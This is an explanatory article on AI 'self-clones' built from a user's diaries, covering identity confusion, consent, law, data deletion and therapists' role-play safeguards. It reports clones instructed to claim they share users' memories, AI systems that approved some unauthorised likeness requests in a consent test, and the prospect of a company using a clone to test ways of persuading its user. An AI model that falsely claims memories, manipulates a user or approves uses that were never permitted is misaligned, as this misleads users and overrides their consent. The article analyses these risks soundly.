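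Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a theory that divides identity into layers, including how you see yourself and how you behave. If Nadia has always thought of herself as patient and learns to sound more patient, her behavior matches her self-image more closely, but it matches less closely if she fakes cheerfulness because her friends liked it in her clone.

According to the paper's abstract, users tend to behave more like their clones, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's behaviour. Participants mostly predicted how they would act if such clones became common. The desire to seem consistent also matters less for a self-clone, because no one else talks to it.

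The exercise trial by He and colleagues comes closest to measuring this confusion. Participants seemed to adopt a fitter version of themselves as their standard, and a questionnaire asked how far they felt they had "become one with the avatar". A high score is a good sign in an exercise programme, which aims for people to see the fitter body as one they could have, but it would be worrying in a chatbot that plays someone's inner critic.

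### Feeling divided or replaced

In 2023, Patrick Yung Kang Lee and colleagues presented 20 people with eight imagined scenarios involving AI clones. Their summary, The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, describes three kinds of concern:

- **Doppelganger-phobia** is fear of the clone itself and of how others might misuse it. Participants worried that a clone could exploit their identity or take their place.
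- **Identity fragmentation** is a disturbance in someone's sense of being one coherent, unique person. Participants worried that they would lose some of their individuality once a copy existed.
- **Living memories** are clones of people the user already knows. Participants worried that such a clone would misrepresent the person, or that they would become too attached to it.

These terms describe worries that people expressed about systems they had never used, not diagnoses. The worry about living memories isn't about self-clones, but a simulated past self could plausibly cause a similar problem. If Nadia often chats with a simulation of herself at twelve, the chatbot's version of that girl may gradually replace the one she remembers.

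Later work repeats these concerns more often than it tests them. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025), a conceptual paper on clones of living people, treats fragmentation as a central risk but presents no data of its own. One clinician in the 2026 interviews feared that a clone that says "we" could cause "personality splitting", but this was also a prediction. The 2023 study, the social media study and the clinician interviews share two researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached it.

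Some users of real AI tools report feeling replaced by them. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) interviewed people who turned to AI for help with personal conversations. One participant sometimes felt as if their partner was "dating the AI instead of themselves". A few others had begun to doubt themselves and question their identity. But most participants described positive effects, such as more confidence, and one said they had absorbed the AI's lessons about how to communicate. The participant who felt replaced was sending the AI's words to someone else. Nadia's clone talks only to her, so it can't take her place with a partner, though she might still compare herself unfavorably with it.

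### Preferring the better version

A self-clone is always available, and it may be kinder and wiser than its user. Shirvani and colleagues worry that people will become attached to it as "me, but better" or "me, who understands". Clinicians they interviewed compared such an attachment to social media addiction or reliance on a parent, and thought users might lose some of their motivation to talk to other people.

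This concern is hard to separate from the appeal of a self-clone, since several prospective users wanted a better version of themselves. If a clone succeeds as a role model, users will probably become somewhat attached to it. That attachment becomes a problem if Nadia enjoys the company of her better self instead of becoming more like it, or if she stops calling people who might disagree with her.

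Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that chatbots' warm and validating replies encourage emotional reliance, while the chatbot has no needs of its own and can't be held to account. A self-clone could encourage the same reliance while also feeling familiar. But AI companions don't always displace human contact. One participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of AI companion users, said that opening up to the AI had made them "more hungry" for social interaction in general. The participant couldn't tell whether their new confidence came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through their problems.

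The existing self-clone trials provide little evidence about attachment because most involved a single conversation. In the British Columbia experiment, many people stopped almost as soon as they had sent the required number of messages, so clones don't seem to be irresistible at first, though that might change after a year of nightly use.

### Users who don't accept the clone

Many people never mistake a self-clone for themselves. Nearly half of the clone users in the British Columbia experiment rated theirs low on believability. In *Rewriting the Self*, 28 participants wrote about something stressful and then read an AI's version of what they had written. Most felt less negative afterward. They felt that the AI's version was closer to the people they hoped to be, but less their own. Some treated it as advice from an outsider and examined it critically.

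This evidence comes from real use, so it should be given more weight than predictions about imagined clones. But it doesn't rule out source confusion, because someone can reject a sentence as unlike them and later remember the idea but forget where it came from.

A variant persona might even make someone's self-image less rigid. A chatbot that plays only the inner critic might help in the same way as the Voice Dialogue sessions, by presenting the criticism as one voice among several. One clinician in the 2026 interviews had seen people's view of their "inner child" change in a similar way. They may first see it as a nuisance that throws tantrums, and later as something that was trying to protect them.

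Another clinician suggested building a clone from someone else's view of the user, such as a parent's or partner's. If Nadia's sister described her, the clone might be bossier than Nadia expects. Nadia could disagree with it and still learn how she comes across. Shirvani and colleagues argue that even accidental mismatches can be useful, because when the clone gets Nadia wrong, she has to work out what would have been right.

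A mirror persona is less useful here because it presents users as they already see themselves. If nobody updates it, it may also keep reminding them of a version of themselves they were leaving behind.

### Who might be more vulnerable

Shirvani and colleagues suggest that the risks to identity may be greater for adolescents, who are still working out who they are and may struggle to separate themselves from the clone's influence. They suggest the same of people with fewer cognitive or emotional resources, and their 2026 paper adds people who already experience identity confusion. One clinician they interviewed thought a self-clone could help adolescents explore questions about identity, while another expected that without guidance adolescents might find it "uncanny or bizarre".

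A psychiatrist in the same interviews worried that a clone could "further ingrain delusions". This is close to the problem of delusional spirals, but someone with psychosis may also be unsure which thoughts are theirs, and a program that speaks as them and seems to know their mind could make it harder to tell. For people who dissociate and have gaps in their memory, false memories are a more obvious concern. The British Columbia clones had instructions to say they remembered things the user thought they should know. Someone with a memory gap can't check such a claim against their own memory, as most users can.

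These clinical inferences are reasonable, but the self-clone studies described so far can't confirm them. The British Columbia experiment screened out people at higher risk, the *Future You* trials recruited only adults, the clinician interviews were about mild, non-clinical problems, and Zindulka and colleagues tested healthy adults.

A change in the boundary between self and simulation is not necessarily harmful to these groups. Some patients in AVATAR therapy came to recognise a hostile voice as part of themselves, and this may have helped them. But a therapist controlled the avatar and could respond to what the patient said.

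### Is the clone you?

Whether Nadia is confused depends partly on whether the clone is literally her. If it were, she would be right to treat its thoughts as hers. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke held that you are the same person as a child in the past if you can remember that child's experiences as your own. Nadia's clone doesn't meet this condition. It can describe what she did at twelve, but it has only read about those experiences, and it can describe invented ones just as fluently.

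Copying causes another difficulty. Suppose the company runs two copies of Nadia's clone and tells one that she has left nursing and the other that she has stayed. They will soon give different answers. They can't both be Nadia, because they differ from each other, and neither has a better claim to be her. Bernard Williams used an argument of this kind against memory-based theories in the 1950s. *Identity from the Outside* makes the related point that you can copy a person's state at one moment, but if you copy a life in progress, the two versions immediately start to diverge.

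Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is not identity but psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits that connect a person over time. More than one successor can have this continuity, so on Parfit's view a copy could preserve much of what matters about Nadia without being her. Today's self-clones are a long way from that, since the digital twins in the largest test tracked the people they were meant to represent only weakly.

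More modestly, the clone may be part of Nadia's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, as other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He had also accepted the address as correct when he wrote it down.

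Nadia's diaries could meet these conditions. If the clone finds an old entry and shows it to her word for word, it works much like Otto's notebook. But if no entry mentions pleasing her father, the clone's sentence is something she has never accepted. On this view, confusion would be like Otto finding a stranger's note in his notebook and taking it for his own. The theory also implies that the clone better qualifies as part of Nadia's mind the more automatically she trusts it, but that trust makes her less likely to notice when it is wrong.

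The remaining possibility is that the clone is a character based on Nadia. Writers on the ethics of digital duplicates see them in roughly this way. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) quotes the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who define digital duplicates as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". "Partial" means that the duplicate leaves things out, and "semi-autonomous" means that it can produce things the person never said. Danaher's post *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024) concludes that the risks are significant and hard to reduce.

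In more recent work, the answer depends on the system and its purpose. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) places digital representations of people on a spectrum from imitation to replication. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts, and lists misrepresentation and the erosion of authentic relationships among the risks. A duplicate accurate enough for rehearsing a job interview may be far too inaccurate for working out why someone became a nurse.

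If the clone is a character, Nadia can be moved by what it says without being confused, just as she might recognise herself in a novel. A novelist who based a character on her might even be right about her father. She becomes confused when she treats what the clone says as a memory or as proof of her motives.

The character view fits current self-clones best, because a language model writes the sentences and fills gaps with what is typical of people in general. A single reply can still combine a real diary entry, which works like Otto's notebook, with an explanation the model made up. To avoid confusion, Nadia needs to know which parts come from the diary and which from the model.

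The character can also change the person it is based on. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) argues that a digital version of someone and the real person affect each other, which blurs the distinction between them. Suppose Nadia comes to believe her clone's claim that she went into nursing to please her father, and writes this in her diary, which the clone then draws on. The clone would now score higher on a test of fidelity, but only because she has changed to match it.

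Sources on digital duplicates contain less about whether the simulation itself has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. *Digital me ontology and ethics* asks whether a digital version of a person could be conscious or have a self. *Identity from the Outside* sets consciousness aside as currently unsolvable and asks instead whether a system is an individual, with goals or resources of its own that events can permanently affect. A company can restore Nadia's clone to yesterday's state, so nothing that happens to it has to have lasting consequences. By this standard, the clone isn't much of an individual, but that doesn't settle whether it has experiences. Any experiences it had would be its own, not Nadia's, even when it says "we".

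## Consent to being modelled

Nadia had to upload her diaries and click a button to agree before her self-clone could write anything. She knew the company would have her diaries, but she probably didn't consider whether it could infer things that weren't in them, go on speaking as her after she had changed, or keep parts of the clone after she left.

One reply is that this matters little because nobody is imitating Nadia against her will. Park and colleagues, who built the English-practice program, write that self-clones avoid many ethical concerns about unauthorised mimicry. McIlroy-Young and colleagues made a more careful version of this argument in 2022.

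### Mimetic models

McIlroy-Young and colleagues define a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on one person's data to predict and simulate what that person would do in new situations. The model must act as the person and respond to whoever interacts with it. This excludes most deepfakes, which are made in advance, and film recommenders that only predict what the person would like.

Most of the worries about consent concern other people using a model of you. A job applicant could rehearse an interview dozens of times with a model of the interviewer, discover that the interviewer owns two dogs and had a difficult divorce, and bring up the right subjects in the real interview. Normally you have to reveal something about yourself to learn such things, and you can't take back a remark that went badly. A model removes both limits, and the interviewer needn't know that it exists.

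McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that issues of privacy and consent "diminish" when the same person is the target, creator and operator of a model, because that person already holds the rights in question. This is fair for somebody who builds a model on their own laptop. But a company usually creates and operates a self-clone, so Nadia is only the target and the interactor, and the argument doesn't cover her.

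The company that holds Nadia's clone, or anyone else with access to it, could use it to test ten ways of asking her for money and see which worked best. Current clones may be too inaccurate for this to work reliably, but more accurate ones would make it easier.

### What one click would have to cover

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreeing to the use of your data is different from agreeing to be modelled. It gives the hypothetical example of Diego, a patient who lets a clinic use his records without realising that it will simulate his reactions to different treatments. The paper proposes separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person, running simulations, intervening, acting on the person's behalf, sharing with others and secondary use.

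For a diary-based clone, there are at least seven things to agree to:

| Layer | What is still open once Nadia offers her diaries |
| --- | --- |
| Collection | Does the company need all of them, or only the years she wants to talk about? |
| Inferences | May it work out things she never wrote, such as why she became a nurse? |
| Likeness | May the clone say "we", copy her style, or use her voice and face? |
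| Each use | May a clone made for reflection also recommend courses or products? |
| Updates | Does tonight's conversation become material for tomorrow's clone? |
| Access | May employees, her therapist or the company's next owner read it or talk to it? |
| Deletion | Does leaving remove only the diaries, or also the conclusions and the cloned voice? |

A longer form wouldn't fully solve this. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) points out that people can't foresee everything a generative model might produce from their data. An actor who records audiobooks can't review every sentence a clone of their voice could speak, and some of those sentences might endorse a politician. Likewise, nobody knows in advance what Nadia's clone will write.

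A user's consent to being modelled can still have value even if she doesn't know what the simulation will say. People start therapy without knowing what the therapist will say, but they know roughly what therapy is for and can stop going. Consent to something open-ended seems reasonable if its purpose has clear limits and leaving is easy, so what the model may be used for and whether the user can delete it matter more than the length of the initial consent form.

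*Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) proposes checking permission every time a system uses someone's likeness. The proposal's five controls are scope, provenance (where a file came from), attribution, settlement (records of use and payment) and revocation, and each has a test. A system passes the revocation test if it blocks requests made after the person withdrew permission.

Ren tested part of this on five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using pictures of one consenting researcher. When the instructions stated that every use needed valid permission, the systems approved all 60 authorised requests in the main English-language test and none of the 300 unauthorised ones. Without that rule, they complied with 12 of 75 unauthorised requests.

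The systems made more mistakes when they also received a note about the picture's origin. With the rule in place but no licence on record, they approved none of 29 requests to use the researcher's face in a skincare advertisement. They approved 5 of 30 with the note, and 8 of 30 when it also listed the requester as the file's copyright holder. All 13 mistaken approvals involved an AI-generated portrait, and the systems seemed to treat a face made by AI as belonging to nobody.

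This matters for self-clones because all their pictures and recordings are AI-generated. The pilot used one person's face and repeated the same prompts, so it shows that the mistake can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. The systems also received a clear record of what the person had allowed. Nadia's company would have to create such a record for each layer and keep it current.

### The friends and relatives in the diary

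Nadia's father, sister and former boyfriend are also in the diary, and nobody asked for their consent. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues faced this problem in *Who are you?* (2026), when they built a clone of one of the researchers from ten years of personal messages. The messages involved 2,949 other people who hadn't explicitly consented. The team removed names, had the model look up messages instead of training on them, and planned to destroy the data when the study closed.

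Removing names protects people, but it makes it harder for a clone to discuss Nadia's family, because the clone can't identify who anyone is. It also protects the people in a diary less than it protects strangers, because anyone who knows Nadia knows who "Dad" is.

Wellyanto and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should move according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. A friend who told Nadia about an affair might expect her to write about it privately but not to give it to a company. If Nadia then asks the clone what her friend would say, it also becomes a rough clone of the friend.

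This problem became more pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, critics objected mainly on behalf of the other person in each conversation, who gets no notice and can't opt out. The researchers want messaging platforms to tell that person and let them refuse, but acknowledge that this can't work for old archives or people who are no longer reachable.

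If Nadia has a clone of herself built from her paper diary, no platform can notify the people she wrote about. Asking them all for consent would be impractical, and it might tell her father things she never wanted him to know. People discuss their relatives with therapists without asking permission, and most of us accept this partly because therapists have to keep it confidential. A company could offer similar protection by keeping the clone private, never training shared models on the diary, and letting Nadia leave particular people out.

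### Hard cases

Some of the most sensitive information may be things Nadia never disclosed. Pistilli and Trevelin recount the story of the retailer Target, whose algorithm identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father reportedly complained about the baby advertisements his teenage daughter was getting, then found out she was pregnant. A clone might similarly infer from Nadia's diary that she drinks too much.

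The clone might also be wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a system that puts missed appointments down to low motivation when the patient had no reliable transport. If Nadia writes less while working nights, the clone might infer that she is withdrawn. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that people should be able to see and dispute what a model infers about their mind. But some people would rather not learn that a program has classed them as depressed, so it makes sense to ask users first which subjects the program may draw conclusions about.

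Users in distress may strongly want a clone of themselves at a time when they are poorly placed to weigh the consequences. Valid consent requires information, a free choice and the capacity to make it, and capacity can change from one day to the next. The clinicians interviewed by Shirvani and colleagues expected users to be vulnerable and to discuss matters such as infidelity. Shirvani and colleagues add that people may overshare because a replica of themselves feels safer than a professional. A partial remedy would be to delay new permissions until the next day while letting people withdraw existing ones immediately.

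In the EU, children can consent to online data processing from age 16, or from as young as 13 if their country allows it. Below that age a parent has to approve, and a parent who reads the child's diary to see what they are approving may learn too much. When an adult uses her childhood diaries to simulate her younger self, as Michelle Huang did, only she can consent. But she is consenting on behalf of a child who did not write the diaries for this purpose, and who often wrote about other children.

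People also change after they consent. One clinician told Shirvani and colleagues that the "client in session 10 isn't going to be the same client" they met in the first. A clone that never updates goes out of date, but if it updates too quickly, one bad week can become part of its personality. The researchers suggest that designers could wait for repeated patterns before changing the clone.

Suppose Nadia leaves nursing and her clone doesn't update. It began as a mirror persona but now simulates her past self, although nobody chose that. She might still find it useful, but she should know that it is out of date. The company could ask her once a year whether to update, relabel or retire it.

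Many commercial assistants have a memory feature that saves facts about the user and brings them into later conversations. These assistants don't look like clones, but Bonagiri and colleagues argue that the label matters less than whether a system makes claims about someone's mind and acts on them. A chatbot comes closer to being a model of its user as it saves more about their beliefs, emotional patterns and weaknesses.

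If Nadia told such an assistant to answer as her, it could become a self-clone in one message, without a new consent screen. Even if she never does, the profile may affect the advice she gets. She can object to a clone's guesses because they appear in its replies, but a profile may contain the same guess about her father without her ever seeing it. She therefore needs to be able to inspect the profile just as much as a clone.

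### How often to say that it's a machine

Nadia knew when she signed up that the clone was a program, but she may forget this an hour into an emotional conversation. Constant reminders would help, but they might also ruin the exercise, much as a therapist could ruin an empty-chair exercise by repeatedly pointing out that the chair is empty.

Shirvani and colleagues propose a compromise. The program explains what it is at the start and in its settings, then lets the conversation run naturally unless there is a safety concern. It adds a brief reminder when the user asks about their deep motives or wants advice on a high-stakes decision. They haven't tested this, but a few examples show where it might work:

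- Nadia asks, "Should we leave Tom?" The request is easy to recognise, and a reminder that the answer is only one possible view comes at the right time.
- The clone writes, without being asked, that she only went into nursing to please her father. A program that checks only her questions will miss this, so it would have to check the clone's replies too.
- A week later, Nadia remembers the idea as her own. Judging by Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment, neither reminder is likely to prevent this, but a saved transcript that marks the clone's suggestions might.
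- Nadia writes that she can't go on. If the clone suddenly stops saying "we" and announces that it is an AI, she may feel abandoned, so the message should also direct her to a person who can help.

The compromise also fails if the clone contradicts its own introduction, as the British Columbia clones did when they claimed to share the user's memories. Much the same team now recommends telling users that a clone's replies aren't memories. The stricter prompts in *AI YOU Town* (2026), a research prototype for digital twins, restrict the twin to approved information about the person, forbid it to claim other experiences and require a truthful answer if someone asks whether it is an AI.

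Reminding people that they are talking to a model may disrupt immersion less than designers fear. People in chairwork know that the other chair is empty, and many still get upset or feel relieved. A clone could show diary quotations in one colour and the model's own sentences in another, so that Nadia could tell them apart without being interrupted. Researchers could test this by varying the reminders and measuring how engaged people were and whether they could say a week later which ideas had come from the clone.

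### What the law covers

Few of these laws were written for self-clones. Some apply as soon as a company handles personal data, others only when someone else sees or hears the likeness. The last column is an interpretation of each rule, since courts have had little chance to consider such cases.

| Law | Main rule | Does it cover a clone shown only to its subject? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection (GDPR) | Rights to see, correct and erase personal data | Yes, if a company runs it |
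| EU AI Act, transparency | Providers must tell people they are dealing with AI, and mark synthetic content | Yes, with an exception to the first duty if it is obvious |
| EU AI Act, manipulation | Bans harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Yes, but the harm must be significant |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised use | Mostly no, because it targets public use and tools for unauthorised copying |
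| Illinois biometric privacy law | Requires written consent to collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry | Probably, if the clone uses either |
| New York's advertising law | Requires disclosure of synthetic performers | No |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Requires notices and a plan for responding to suicidal users | Probably, if it can sustain a relationship |
| New York's AI companion law | Requires notices at the start and every three hours | Probably, if it remembers past sessions and asks unprompted questions about feelings |
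| China's draft rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | Would require notices and prompts to take breaks | Probably, if it offers emotional interaction to the public |

The GDPR gives Nadia the most control. Consent has to be specific to each purpose, and she can withdraw it at any time. Her personal data includes other people's opinions of her. In 2017 the EU's highest court decided that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a clone's conclusions about Nadia should count as her personal data, which she can see and challenge.

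Correcting an inference may be difficult in practice because, as Bonagiri and colleagues note, it may exist only as a pattern of numbers inside a model, with no entry to correct. The GDPR also restricts important decisions made entirely by machines, but a remark about Nadia's father isn't a decision, however much it affects her. Californian law treats inferences used to build a profile as personal information, but its right to deletion covers only information a business collected from the consumer.

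If Nadia runs the clone at home for her own use, the GDPR doesn't apply to her because of its household exemption. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that this isn't the same as having permission from the people in the archive. A company that hosts the clone has no such exemption, so Nadia's sister could in principle ask it to erase passages about her, but only if she knew the clone existed.

The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must receive the information by their first interaction. Providers must also make synthetic text, sound and images detectable as such, a requirement that would cover a cloned voice that only Nadia hears.

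Deployers must label deepfakes, but the term "deployers" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A clinic might therefore have to label a realistic video of an older Nadia, while Nadia could make the same video for herself without a label. Deployers must also tell people when a system recognises emotions from biometric data. A company running a program like *InnerSelf*, which estimates the user's mood from their speech, would probably have to tell its users that it does so.

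These notices mostly guard against users mistaking an AI for a human, which users of self-clones rarely do. Nadia knows she is talking to an AI. She also needs to know that the sentence about her father was a guess, which the notices don't disclose. California's law requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, but it requires reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Under New York's law, the nine-minute conversations in the British Columbia experiment would have included only the first notice.

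The AI Act's ban on manipulation is more relevant to the problem because it applies whether or not anyone else sees the clone. It has been in force since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A simulated future self that secretly promoted an advertiser's courses might violate the ban, but only if it distorted the user's decision and was likely to cause significant harm. The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers age, disability and social or economic situation, so heartbreak alone wouldn't bring a user under its protection.

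Laws on likeness are usually written for replicas that an audience will see. Ren notes that New York's advertising rule, in force since June 2026, doesn't cover recognisable real people, because it defines a synthetic performer as someone who can't be identified. California's AB 2602, in force since 2025, is a more useful model. It can void a contract for a performer's digital replica if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had no lawyer or union. The law applies to replicas that replace a performer's own work, so it wouldn't help Nadia, but her consent form could meet the same standard of specificity.

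China's Civil Code goes further than most likeness laws. It requires consent to make someone's image as well as to publish it, and extends similar protection to voices. If a licence to use someone's image has no fixed term, either side can end it with reasonable notice. The same rule would be a sensible default for a self-clone.

### What deletion can remove

How much Nadia can take back depends on where the company put her diaries. Diaries in a prompt are the easiest to withdraw, because the model no longer has them if the company leaves them out of the next prompt. Copies may remain in records of old conversations, including those held by the model's supplier.

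A memory store is harder to clear completely. The company can delete a diary entry and the list of numbers the search program uses to find it. But if the system has already used that entry to write a summary saying that Nadia's sister drinks, deleting the entry won't delete the summary unless the company recorded which entries it came from. Similarly, when OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in 2024, deleting a conversation didn't delete the memories made from it.

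Consent is hardest to withdraw when the data has been used for training. If the company fine-tuned a separate model for Nadia, it can delete that model. If it added her diaries to the training data of a model that everyone uses, their influence is spread across the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pistilli and Trevelin note that consent takes a moment to give, but withdrawing it fully would mean retraining the model. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that alter the trained model instead, but it is hard to prove that these remove all of the data's influence.

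A cloned voice can involve another company. Park and colleagues cloned each learner's voice from about 30 seconds of speech using an ElevenLabs service, so a request to delete the voice must also reach the supplier. *Digital Doppelgangers* asks whether a company may keep versions derived from a clone after its owner deletes it. The contract should settle that question before Nadia uploads anything.

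Companies can honour a withdrawal much more easily if they plan for it. Shirvani and colleagues recommend keeping training separate from running the clone, storing data encrypted on the user's device where possible, and providing a simple way to wipe everything. Nadia still couldn't verify the deletion by chatting with the clone, because a clone that no longer mentions her father may only have been told to avoid him. An independent audit of the stored files would be better evidence.

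Even deleting the clone completely wouldn't undo its effect on Nadia. If she now believes that she became a nurse to please her father, she will probably go on believing it.

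## Clinicians' safeguards and whether software can provide them

Deleting a self-clone can't undo what it has led someone to believe, so most of the protection has to come before and during the conversation. Therapists who run role-plays have routines for protecting clients at both stages. Suppose Nadia works on her harsh self-criticism with a therapist who uses chairwork, instead of with her clone.

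### Before anyone changes chairs

The therapist first decides whether Nadia should do the exercise at all by checking for contraindications, which are reasons not to use a treatment with a particular person. In their pilot with depressed patients, Kroener and colleagues excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, acute suicidality or drug problems. Their first screening covered only age, main diagnosis and command of German. In the longer interview that followed, they identified someone who was acutely suicidal and referred that person to inpatient care.

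Contraindications differ between therapies. Psychosis rules people out of that pilot, but AVATAR therapy is designed to treat it. Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of an Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid*, planned to exclude people who refused all medication, couldn't pick out one dominant voice to work on or couldn't tolerate the assessment. Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices*, added acute mental health crisis to the exclusions. Suitability therefore depends on the diagnosis, whether the person can get through the exercise and whether the therapist is prepared for that kind of patient.

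Some therapies build this ability first. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of a novel dialogical therapy* describes Talking With Voices, in which clients begin learning coping and grounding skills (ways of bringing attention back to the present) in the first four or so sessions and start the dialogue with their voices later.

The next safeguard is an explanation, so that Nadia knows what she is agreeing to. For *Chairwork in schema therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2023), Josek, Schaich and colleagues interviewed 29 people in Germany with this condition, which involves unstable emotions and relationships. Schema therapy divides the self into "modes", including the Punitive Parent, a particularly hateful inner critic. Thirteen of the 29 said that a short explanation or preparation had made chairwork easier to start. One was glad that the therapist explained it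 briefly and then suggested just trying it.

Nadia and the therapist also agree on a way to stop. In AVATAR therapy, patients can press a button that ends the session and replaces the avatar with a pleasant scene. In *A case series to test the acceptability, feasibility and preliminary efficacy*, which adapts the therapy for anorexia, people could stop by saying "stop" or a phrase of their own.

A stop signal works only if the therapist obeys it. One person told Josek and colleagues about reaching breaking point and saying "No, no more". The therapist replied that they still had five minutes. Three of the 29 felt pressured to go on, but four were glad that their therapist had insisted on using the technique. An agreed phrase helps the therapist tell these cases apart. If Nadia says "I hate this", the therapist can encourage her, but if she says the phrase, the therapist stops.

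The therapist then demonstrates. In the pilot by Kroener and colleagues, the therapist stood behind each chair in turn and spoke as an example critic and an example anxious self. This shows the client what to do. Seeing the therapist risk embarrassment first probably helps too, since 11 of the 29 people in the German interviews had felt embarrassed or ashamed during chairwork.

If a reluctant patient's "inner protector" refused permission to continue, the pilot's first session became a dialogue with the protector. One patient had no goals for the session because her protector was so active. She and the therapist identified her belief that not talking about depressive symptoms would protect her from them.

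### Keeping the exercise bearable

The window of tolerance is the range of emotional arousal within which a client can still think and benefit from an exercise. Pugh, who wrote a manual on chairwork, says therapists aim for emotion that is high but tolerable. The right amount of pressure depends on the client. Shahar describes some clients who arrive overwhelmed and need help to calm down, and others who have little access to their feelings and tend to intellectualise. An insult from the critic's chair that barely affects someone in the second group could be too much for someone in the first.

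Going past the limit can do harm. In *When You Thought That There Is No One and Nothing*, a study of psychodrama with abused women, all the women found role reversal the hardest part. It sometimes released intense emotion, which could be healing but also risked re-traumatising them. The group leaders managed this risk by keeping strictly to a sequence of warm-up, role-play and sharing.

The therapist can also step in. In AVATAR therapy, the therapist can stop speaking as the avatar at any moment, and in the anorexia version the dialogue lasts only five to ten minutes. In the German interviews, 14 people said that when they were stuck, it had helped when the therapist suggested words for a mode. Four appreciated the therapist limiting how long the Punitive Parent could speak. Three were particularly impressed by carrying its chair out of the room, and one of them now imagines leaving that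 mode in a box outside the front door.

Therapists disagree about how much to restrain a hostile part. Schema therapists fight the Punitive Parent, whereas Voice Dialogue facilitators are gentler with the critic. *Psychological Interventions for Working with Trauma and Distressing Voices* describes a similarly respectful approach to heard voices. The therapist talks with the voice to learn what purpose it serves, often while the client speaks for it from a different chair.

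### Coming out of the role

After speaking as her critic, Nadia goes back to the chair she started in. Indramohan and colleagues describe this as part of every Voice Dialogue session. The facilitator helps the client separate from one part before they explore another, so the critic's mood doesn't carry over.

De-roling is a deliberate step that ends a role-play and returns the participant to their ordinary identity. *Persona non grata* (2017), a systematic review of drama therapy, found five purposes for it:

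- moving out of the enactment
- sharing and reflecting on it
- letting go of the character or of an unpleasant feeling
- setting boundaries that create distance
- learning from the character and keeping some of its qualities

In *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*, an actor who plays patients for medical training describes the role as a coat that holds all the character's problems and that you hang up before walking away. Another had played a bad-news scene 28 times without finding it taxing, because "I'm not drawing on any personal thing". Nadia is drawing on personal things, so she can't leave everything behind when she steps out of the role.

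*When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on protecting the mental health of people who test AI systems by posing as malicious users, distinguishes de-roling from debriefing. De-roling reinforces who someone is apart from the character they played, while debriefing has them reflect on the experience with other people.

De-roling is awkward with a self-clone because the program played Nadia, and she has to separate herself from its version of her. The program could stop saying "we", announce that the exercise is over and ask her to name something the clone got wrong about her.

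Debriefing seems to matter a lot to clients. Twenty-four of the 29 people in the German interviews called it important. Fifteen had felt emotional pain right after chairwork, while nine had felt relieved. Some therapists also helped clients plan something pleasant for afterwards, such as coffee with a friend. In the AVATAR2 trial, the therapist returned to the patient's room after each dialogue and asked how hostile the avatar had seemed and how anxious the patient had felt. The answers also provided a record of how the therapy was going.

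The therapist's responsibility continues between sessions. Talking With Voices allows up to four booster sessions after the main course. The first large AVATAR trial recorded every session so others could check the therapists' work. Craig and colleagues also planned to search clinical notes for events such as self-harm, suicide attempts and hospital admissions, report any they found to an independent committee, and end therapy if a patient's mental state deteriorated significantly.

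Supervision protects clients from mistakes a therapist may not notice, such as pushing on through the last five minutes of a session, and can also help therapists who are too cautious. Ng, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Therapists' experiences of chairwork with children and adolescents*, interviewed 12 therapists in seven countries. They recommend fitting the exercise to the young person's stage of development, and using supervision and peer support to address therapists' own hesitations.

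### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

None of these studies compared the same exercise with and without a particular safeguard. The evidence for most of the safeguards is patients' opinions or therapists' usual practice.

Explanation, debriefing and help with finding words have the best support, because patients in the German interviews said these had helped. All 29 patients reported lasting benefits from chairwork, and 83% thought the benefits outweighed the downsides. But only two of them had dropped out, and Josek and colleagues invited only people who had received at least five months of therapy, so the study would have missed anyone who left in the first month because of chairwork.

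Screening is clearly sensible, but the pilot by Kroener and colleagues was too small to show that it makes the exercise safe. They measured suicidal thoughts and judged the treatment safe at every assessment. Even if nobody in a group of seven comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 35% (at 95% confidence).

De-roling is based mainly on custom. *The Psychological and Physiological Benefits of the Arts* summarises a study in which actors' dissociation, a sense of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings, rose significantly after they performed. This suggests that performing may have an effect that de-roling could undo, but it doesn't show that de-roling undoes it.

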